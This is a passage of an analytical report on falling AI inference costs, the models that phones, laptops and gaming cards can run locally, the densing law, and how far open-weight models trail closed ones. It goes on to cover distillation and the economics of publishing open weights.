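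This calculation includes the savings from smaller models in algorithmic progress, which Gundlach and colleagues define broadly enough to cover distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. All three let a developer get the same ability from fewer active parameters, and halving the active parameters roughly halves the arithmetic for each token. Other improvements make a model of the same size cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

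*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this threefold figure closely matches the estimate from Ho and colleagues' line of work and Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while Ho and colleagues measured the cost of training them.

Someone who runs a model on a laptop they already own doesn't benefit from better hardware or lower provider profit margins. Of the 5- to 12-fold yearly decline, they benefit only from the part that comes from algorithms, about threefold. They may not get even all of that, since a mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory.

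### What could slow the decline

Some of these savings can't continue indefinitely. Once a provider charges little more than its costs, it has little margin left to cut. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that there is probably a size below which a model can't carry out long and varied tasks well, however skilfully its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models already seem more brittle than their benchmark scores imply. If so, part of the measured decline in costs comes from models that do well on benchmarks but less well in practical use.

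The cost of catching up could also fall more slowly for other reasons. If large efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, they will slow when companies stop making their runs larger. Followers who depend on distillation would also fall further behind if developers kept their best models private or found a way to block copying.

Longer reasoning can raise the cost of a task even while tokens become cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model needs 100 times as many tokens to do slightly better, the task costs ten times more. Something like this has been happening at the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending per question. The association was much weaker in mathematics and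 software.

Toby Ord argues that reasoning is a lasting cost, because the user pays for it every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given task falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds.

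If a task cost $50,000 when a model could first do it, it would cost $500 two years later if costs fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold a year. At the 40% yearly decline that Zhu measured across the market, it would cost $18,000, and few people could afford it even if the weights were free.

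## What phones, laptops and gaming cards can run

A model that is free to download still requires a machine that can hold its weights in memory and read them quickly. Two short formulas are enough to work out most of what a given machine can run.

### Memory and bandwidth

The first formula gives the memory a model needs:

memory in GB ≈ (billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory

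At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 16 GB of memory. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and needs about 372 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and needs about 1.4 terabytes, as much as eleven of the best-equipped MacBook Pros combined.

Most of the working memory goes to the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI drew up a memory budget for Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. With 8,000 tokens of text, the cache takes about 7 GB and other software about 2 GB, which leaves room for roughly 40 billion weights at 4 bits each. A reasoning model can easily write 20,000 tokens. The cache then takes about 16 GB and the limit falls to around 25 billion weights,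 although some techniques shrink the cache.

The second formula gives the highest speed at which a model can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth in GB per second ÷ GB of active weights

Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read its memory. The processor has to read every active weight to produce each token, and on a personal device the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A data centre can read the weights once and use them for many customers, but a laptop with one user can't. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that handling 64 requests together on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times more accuracy per unit of energy than handling them one at a time.

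The table applies both formulas to five machines. The ordinary laptop and the workstation are illustrations with round numbers.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Model at 4 bits | Size of weights | Speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 30 tokens/s |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 120 GB/s | 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 30 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro (M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | 41 tokens/s |
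| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | 119 tokens/s |
| High-memory workstation | 512 GB | 800 GB/s | GLM-5.2 | 372 GB (20 GB active) | 40 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower than the formula allows. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 8 to 12 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight model on an M4 Max laptop, where the formula allows about 14. That is still faster than most people read, but it is slow for a reasoning model because the user has to wait for the intermediate steps. Even at 40 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes more than eight minutes.

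### Fewer bits and fewer active weights

A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 in 16 bits, so each stored weight only approximates the trained one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect on eight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 16 bits to 8, and by about as much again from 8 to 4. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduced energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

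For a given amount of memory, a larger model stored in fewer bits per weight usually does better than a smaller model stored in more, at least down to 4 bits. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits and takes up slightly more memory than the 4-bit Qwen3-14B.

Some developers now train models for 4-bit storage. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so people who download it lose almost no quality to compression. Others compress models below 4 bits after training. A programmer known as antirez fitted DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, into 81 GB by storing most of them in about 2 bits each and the most sensitive ones in 8. The published benchmark scores for V4 Flash come from the full-precision version, and the laptop version will perform somewhat worse.

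A mixture-of-experts model runs faster because it uses only some of its weights for each token, but it still needs memory for all of them because the subset changes from token to token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from early 2026, has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion per token, while the company's Qwen3.6 27B, from the same period, uses all of its 27 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the larger model needs nearly 15 times as much memory but reads only 8.5 GB per token, compared with 13.5 GB for the smaller one, so it could be faster on a machine with enough memory to run either.

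This makes mixture-of-experts models a good match for laptops with a lot of fairly slow memory, and a poor match for gaming cards, which have very fast memory but not much of it. On an M4 Max laptop, gpt-oss-120b writes 40 to 60 tokens a second because it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. Its file is 63 GB, about twice what an RTX 5090 can hold. The card's owner could keep the rest of the weights in the computer's main memory, but the model would then run much more slowly.

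### Phones, batteries and heat

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran small models on an iPhone 16 Pro. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B answered 38% of their test questions correctly, took about 37 seconds per question and drew 9.5 watts. At 16 bits, it answered 42.5% correctly but took a minute and a half per question. A desktop Mac with an M4 Max chip ran the 4-bit version in 3.5 seconds per question.

A phone battery holds roughly 14 watt-hours, so at 9.5 watts it would last about an hour and a half, or some 140 answers, even if the screen used no power. Phones also have no fan and slow their processors when they get hot. These limits matter little for occasional questions but would be a problem for an assistant that works in the background all day. Laptops have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a laptop draws 60 watts while it generates text, a 100-watt-hour battery, about the largest that airlines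 allow without special permission, lasts an hour and 40 minutes.

In practice, phones run models with around 4 billion weights. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, reports in *Pocket Power* that one of these, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, matches GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's flagship 23 months earlier. Such comparisons depend heavily on the test. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a phone-sized model from August 2025, scored 61% on the science exam GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a much broader range of subjects, it scored 52% and GPT-4o scored 74%. A model like this can rewrite a message or work through a short problem without an internet connection, but it is a poor replacement for GPT-4o as a source of general knowledge.

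### How far a gaming card is behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card can run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the trend line for the best model of any size, open or closed, with the trend line for the best open-weight model that fits on the top Nvidia gaming card of the day. The size limit was 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. The gaming-card models trailed by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. They trailed by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

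For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights and scored 74% on the same test.

The four measures overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both of the exams. Epoch AI also warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models can train them towards well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* gives some evidence of this among open models in general, finding them 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If small models benefit at least as much from public tests, the LM Arena figure of about a year is probably the best of the four. But two of Epoch AI's choices tend to make the measured lag longer, since it left out models that spill over into main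 memory and those compressed below 4 bits.

The 8,000-token assumption also matters more than it did, because many of the best small models now reason at length. The cache for a long answer can take up memory that Epoch AI allotted to the model's weights.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks progress on one kind of machine from May 2024 to May 2026, but it does not measure how far local models trail the frontier. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory throughout. In May 2024 the best model it could run at a usable speed was Meta's Llama 3 70B, which scores 10 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. The best in October 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scores 33. By May 2026 the laptop could run V4 Flash, which scores 47, and Qwen3.6 27B, which scores 46.

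The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That comparison doesn't mean much, because a score of 40 on an index doesn't represent twice as much intelligence as a score of 20. The result for Qwen3.6 27B is more useful. The model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for a gaming card, so the best model for such a card scored within a point of the best model for a laptop with four times the memory.

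### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

Exam scores are weak evidence of how well a model answers the questions people ask. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on about a million questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and a few tens of thousands were exam questions. They report that local models can handle 88.7% of single questions. An answer to a chat message counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. Answers to the other questions had to be correct.

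The 88.7% figure overstates what one person's computer could do, because it counts a question as answered if any of the 20 models got it right. Nobody knows in advance which model that will be, and on multiple-choice questions some correct answers are lucky guesses. By the same method, the local models beat the best of three frontier models on three of the four question sets, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to the larger number of local models to choose from.

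The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on about 71% of questions, but it needs a laptop or workstation with a lot of memory. Qwen3-32B did nearly as well, at 69.5%, and fits on a gaming card with its weights stored at 4 bits. Qwen3-14B succeeded on about 60%. The best local model succeeded on 89% of the chat messages but only 65% of the reasoning problems.

Local models have improved quickly. The best of 2023 succeeded on 23% of the questions, and the best of 2024 on 49%. If the standard is Qwen3-235B, a person who mostly wants help with writing and ordinary questions could already get by with a local model in 2025. People used to the best closed models of 2026 may expect more.

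### The densing law

The idea that ever smaller models can do the same work has a name and a number. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights a standard reference model would need to get the same scores. A 3-billion-weight model that performs as well as a 6-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2.

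To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with between 5 million and 800 million weights. They fitted a curve for how prediction errors on test answers fall as models grow, and a second curve for how benchmark scores rise as those errors fall. Running both curves backwards turns any model's score into an effective size. They did this for 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed

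ln(density) = A × t + B

with A about 0.007 a day, which means a doubling every 3.3 months. A later version with 51 models, covering February 2023 to April 2025, gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. In other words, the number of weights needed for a given score halves every three and a half months.

There are three reasons to be careful with this number. The largest reference model is far smaller than most of the models being measured, so many effective sizes are extrapolated far beyond the reference data. Xiao and colleagues say the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks. Their group also develops small models, including MiniCPM, which serves as a leading example of high density.

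Models released after the study allow a rough test of the law. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion weights, in August 2025. According to the law, about 22 billion weights should have been enough to match it eight and a half months later, when Qwen3.6 27B came out. The Qwen model has slightly more than that and beat gpt-oss-120b by 13 points on the Artificial Analysis index. On this measure, progress has been at least as fast as the law implies. However, part of the gain comes from longer chains of reasoning, which take more time and battery on a personal device.

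The densing law does not appear to hold for knowledge of facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a particular museum was founded or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work these out by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests that it can store only 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per weight. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

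This limits the law to skills such as reasoning and programming, which are mostly what the five benchmarks test. Li calls it a falsification of the law, which is too strong. Li also found that the total number of weights in a mixture-of-experts model predicts its factual knowledge better than the number of active weights does. A small model can make up for some of its missing knowledge by searching the web or a reference library on the same computer, but it has to detect when a search is needed.

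### GLM-5.2 on a gaming card

Ahmad Osman, who runs the local-AI company Osmantic, has made the most specific forecast. In his talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), he expects a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk, and calls this conservative. It would have to be a smaller model, since GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on the card.

Shrinking the model from 372 GB to 32 GB is about a twelvefold reduction, or three and a half halvings, which would take just over a year at the densing law's rate. But weights can't fill the whole card. Under Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion weights, the model has to shrink almost 19-fold, which takes about 15 months. Long answers lower the limit to 25 billion, so the model has to shrink 30-fold, which takes 17 months and brings the date close to Osman's.

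The real requirement may be lower because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do worse than ordinary ones with the same total number of weights, so a model that used all its weights for every token could match GLM-5.2 with fewer than 744 billion. However, the law would have to hold for more than two years beyond the data it is based on.

Osman doesn't name a benchmark, and whether the forecast comes true probably depends on which one is used. Two or three months after the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 came out, Qwen3.6 27B beat it on some programming tests, though the larger model still wins several tests of knowledge and reasoning. By late 2027, a model running on a gaming card may well match GLM-5.2 on programming and mathematics exams. If Li is right, it won't store as many facts as GLM-5.2, because no improvement in training has made facts take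 up less space.

### Long tasks

Agent tasks are the hardest test for a personal device. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave open-weight models 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, and 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The strongest model, MiniMax-M2.5, ran in compressed form on an M4 Max desktop and completed 14% of the GAIA questions and 37.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, which would fit on a gaming card, completed 6% of the GAIA questions.

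The hardware was only a small part of the problem. MiniMax-M2.5 scored only about two percentage points higher on each benchmark when it ran without the compression on eight data-centre chips. But it finished roughly 11 times faster, which may matter a great deal to an agent's owner. The scores are rough because there were so few tasks.

Agents also read a lot of text. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that writing speed falls by 30 to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely practical on a 128 GB laptop beyond 64,000 tokens. A programming agent can pass that length by reading a few large files.

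These weaknesses are shrinking too. Osman says local models first became practical inside programming tools such as Claude Code with Z.AI's GLM-4.5 family, whose smaller model, GLM-4.5 Air, needed at least four 24 GB RTX 3090 cards. Better models now run on one such card. Osman gives no measurements for this, so it is evidence that local agents have become useful to an enthusiast, but not that they are close to the best closed ones.

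### Dearer memory

Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated that the largest memory available on a local machine grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. They also warned that higher memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models, and memory prices rose sharply in 2026.

When Epoch AI published its comparison in August 2025, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives the current price. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the cheapest in Germany cost more than €5,200 in September, during a shortage of memory chips. That was about two and a half times Nvidia's list price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months, and Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price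 Hikes This Month*, expected Nvidia to add up to $500 more in November. The machines Osman names for running GLM-5.2 itself, Nvidia's DGX Station or a server with eight professional cards, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

If the price of memory doubles, a fixed budget buys half as much, but under the densing law, a model half the size will be equally capable three and a half months later. Older cards also gain from better models. An RTX 3090, which Nvidia launched in 2020, has enough memory for Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits.

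High prices limit ownership of such machines more. In August 2025, hosting companies charged about 45 cents per million output tokens for Qwen3-32B. At that price, a $5,000 card would have to generate 11 billion tokens to pay for itself, which would take three and a half years running nonstop at 100 tokens a second, even with free electricity. Few people will buy one to save money, so most buyers will be people who want privacy or control, or who wanted the card for games anyway.

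## How far open models trail closed ones, and who will keep publishing them

Developers chose to publish nearly every model that people run on their own hardware. The quality of those models depends on how quickly these developers catch up with closed ones, and on whether they keep publishing. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in 2026 range from two to ten months, largely because people measure the lag differently.

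### When to start the clock

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take the day an open model's weights became public and count back to the first day a closed model on the market had an equal or better score. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

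Open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until the next open release. If a new open model arrives every 90 days and is 64 days behind at release, the lag averages 109 days.

Epoch AI calculates an average lag between open and closed models. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months and 8 points.

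Two details of Epoch AI's rule shorten the measured lag. An open model counts as matching a closed one if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data, so a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The rule also measures the lag from the last day the closed model was the best available, whereas Raschka measures it from the first. If a closed model launches on 1 January and leads until 1 March, an open model that matches it on 1 April is three months behind by Raschka's count and one month behind by Epoch AI's.

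CAISI, the US government's testing centre, runs its own tests on an open model and looks for the closed model with the most similar results. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 that June, and CAISI (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

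The lag can also be estimated from the length of tasks that models complete. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do, and that the length they can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, which could bias its estimate, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's.

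The study on the forum LessWrong that found a longer lag on private tests than on public ones used 17 benchmarks. It measured the lag as the time from when a closed model first passed a given score until an open model did.

| Source | Period or model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 by the stricter rule |
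| LessWrong study | 2026, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong study | 2026, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November and December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

Extending such trends is an unreliable way to predict when the lag will disappear. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, which would bring them level with closed models in about 11 months if the open and closed growth rates both held. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended a trend on an Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the lag would disappear on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin also found that the lag held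 steady at around five months across 18 benchmarks.

### Tests that developers can see

The lag in the LessWrong study is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. All developers train towards public benchmarks to some extent, but Epoch AI suggests that open developers do so more aggressively, and gives this as one reason its own four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

Results on public and private tests can differ widely, as shown by the figures Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, the open-weight model it released in December 2026. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On a test that Amazon built from its own engineering work and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable scored 78.7. On Amazon's longest tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable scored 72.6.

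Ergo's top ranking among open models on these private tests deserves some suspicion, because Amazon was promoting a product. The comparison between Kimi and Fable is more believable because Amazon developed neither, though it is a large investor in Anthropic. Nathan Lambert had reached a similar view of Artificial Analysis's main index without Amazon's data. He bet in Interconnects that the index no longer represented the frontier well and that open models were not really closer to closed ones than ever.

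Private tests can also make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's service and use another company's copy of the model. A badly configured copy gives worse answers. The LessWrong study raises this possibility but does not measure how large the effect is.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at judging from photographs how far someone had got in assembling IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in hacking. Mozilla reports that when a test hid several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. But Kimi K3 debuted in first place when developers voted blind on website code.

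### What the lag leaves out

All these measures compare models that outsiders can test. If Anthropic or OpenAI has a better model that it hasn't released, the true lag is longer. Cloutier and colleagues estimated a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5. Adding that delay to Epoch AI's figure of four months would nearly double it. Publishers of open models also wait before releasing weights, which offsets part of the difference. Import AI (2026) reported that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was still waiting for the weights of Kimi K3 so that it could test them, though the model was already out.

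Months and points can also give different impressions of the same gap. Epoch AI describes its 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By that comparison, a four-month lag seems to understate the gap, though the 5% rule accounts for some of the difference. Months are the natural unit for a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous skill, while a customer choosing between two models today needs to know the difference in ability.

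A lag can't be measured until an open model has caught up, so every figure in the table describes a lead that has already disappeared. Closed models still lead on Amazon's longest tasks, where Fable 5.2 scores 72.6 and the best open model scores 20.5. That is still well above the 7.3 scored by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. Nobody knows how long open models will take to reach Fable 5.2's level, and four months is a guess based on easier tasks.

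Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the tests of that period until July 2024. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek took eight and a half months to catch up. Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of dependable agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months.

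According to Raschka, DeepSeek's R1 matched a closed model only 130 days older when it launched in January 2025, whereas Cloutier and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek didn't catch up until it updated R1 that May. The difference in their tests alone changes the lag by about four months.

If the gap does move in cycles, a short lag late in one cycle is a poor guide to the lag in the next. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, declared that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024. K3 was a very strong model, but a single release is weak evidence that the lag has permanently disappeared.

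### How much followers owe to distillation

Closed developers say that followers catch up partly by distilling their models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Google has complained that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. Even if true, these accusations don't show how much the copied answers improved the followers' models.

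Epoch AI's estimates from April 2026 suggest that distilling a model takes little data. Developers can distil R1's reasoning into another model with about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The training compute saved by distillation varies with the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the savings were several-fold on the science exam GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. The evidence for savings across a broad range of abilities is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed comparable models while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method.

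Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold, which is roughly the computing advantage of the richest American companies. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while its 32-billion-weight copy scored 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-weight copy scored 28.9%. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also needs large amounts of its own trial and error, so the follower still has to build the systems for that.

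Suppose closed developers blocked distillation completely, and that distillation had reduced the computing followers needed by a factor of three to five. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, followers with a fixed amount of computing would reach that ability six to eight months later than they otherwise would. If they tripled their spending each year, the delay would be about four to six months. A four-month lag would therefore grow to roughly eight to twelve months. This estimate is crude. Some of the tenfold decline probably comes from distillation itself, in which case a block would slow the decline and the lag could be even longer.

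A complete block is unlikely, however, because closed developers sell their models' answers. They can ban suspicious accounts, but a patient follower can spread its requests over many ordinary-looking ones. Keeping the best model private is more reliable, but the developer then gives up the income from it.

Followers also have other ways to learn. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several companies had their own reasoning models, sometimes using several times less computing power. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Once one company has published a strong open model, everyone else can distil from it. A block would therefore mainly slow the open developers nearest the frontier, and the others would be delayed because they would have to wait for those developers' models.

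Distillation and imitation help a follower catch up, but not get ahead. Epoch AI thinks getting ahead depends most on computing power, and expects the gap between American and Chinese companies to stay or widen over the next two or three years because export controls limit the chips that China can buy.

### Who publishes, and what they get for it

China has the largest group of publishers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax release large models, and Tencent and Baidu have released others. In the United States, Amazon and Meta published large models in the autumn of 2026, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron series, and Google and OpenAI have released smaller models. Europe's best-known publisher is the French company Mistral. A Swiss public consortium has also trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. European models are some way behind.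 In Amazon's run of DeepSWE, Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1, compared with 74.2 for Ergo and 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

For some of these companies, a free model helps sell something else. Amazon rents out computers, so it earns money when customers run Ergo in its cloud. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a faster version of Ergo will run at 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's own chips, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Anyone may download the weights, but few customers could match that speed on their own machines. Nvidia sells the chips that most people use to run open models at scale.

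A company without much hardware has a different reason to publish its weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new users for a time because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). If it publishes its weights, companies with enough chips can serve the customers it has to turn away.

Publishing a model also attracts developers, who build tools around it and are then slow to switch. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were open, and Chinese companies had made seven of them. OpenRouter isn't representative, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through it. But in Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. A successful open model also leads competitors to publish theirs. Baidu had been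 committed to closed models until DeepSeek's R1 became famous, and then it published ERNIE 4.5.

National strategy is harder to separate from marketing. Governments may want foreign programmers to depend on their country's models, or want a model that no foreign company can switch off. The Swiss project clearly has the second aim. Meta and Amazon each advertised their 2026 releases as the best American open-weight models, which suggests that they expect some customers to avoid Chinese ones. Governments that encourage publication could also stop it for strategic reasons, and China's companies would have little choice but to comply.

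### Free for some

These benefits don't automatically pay for the next training run. Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, which is less than a single frontier training run costs. Investors are covering the difference for now. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July the market valued it at $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Shareholders who bought at that price will eventually want profits.

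Publishers have begun to charge their largest users. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, as unrestricted. Three months later Moonshot required commercial licences for large-scale use of K3. It then asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free") describes Z.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax as turning open licences into a way to collect money abroad. Meta's newest licence has what the company calls limited commercial terms, and Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. DeepSeek instead raised the price of output from its own service by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026.

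The new terms won't affect someone who runs K3 at home, on very expensive hardware, but they will affect companies that host it. A host that pays Moonshot 30% of its revenue has to charge 43% more to keep the same amount. Competition between hosts has so far kept the price of open models close to the cost of running them, and a revenue share would raise the lowest price they can charge without losing money. But the share could also fund further open models, so stricter terms may be what makes continued releases possible.

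### Meta's return, and what a narrower supply would look like

Meta has changed direction more often than any other large publisher. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay favouring open models, arguing among other reasons that the wider community would find problems and improve Meta's products. By April 2026 the company was offering its new model, Muse Spark, only as a closed service. It began releasing open models again in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In October it published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights.

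Meta's return to open release is only partial, and Chen (2026) notes the conditions in the title of *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Muse Spark Open came out about six months after the first Muse Spark. Meta now gives away a good model while selling a better one, which may be the easiest arrangement for a company to sustain because the free model attracts developers without competing with the paid one. If most publishers did the same, the lag between closed and open models would depend more on how long they chose to wait than on how fast they could catch up.

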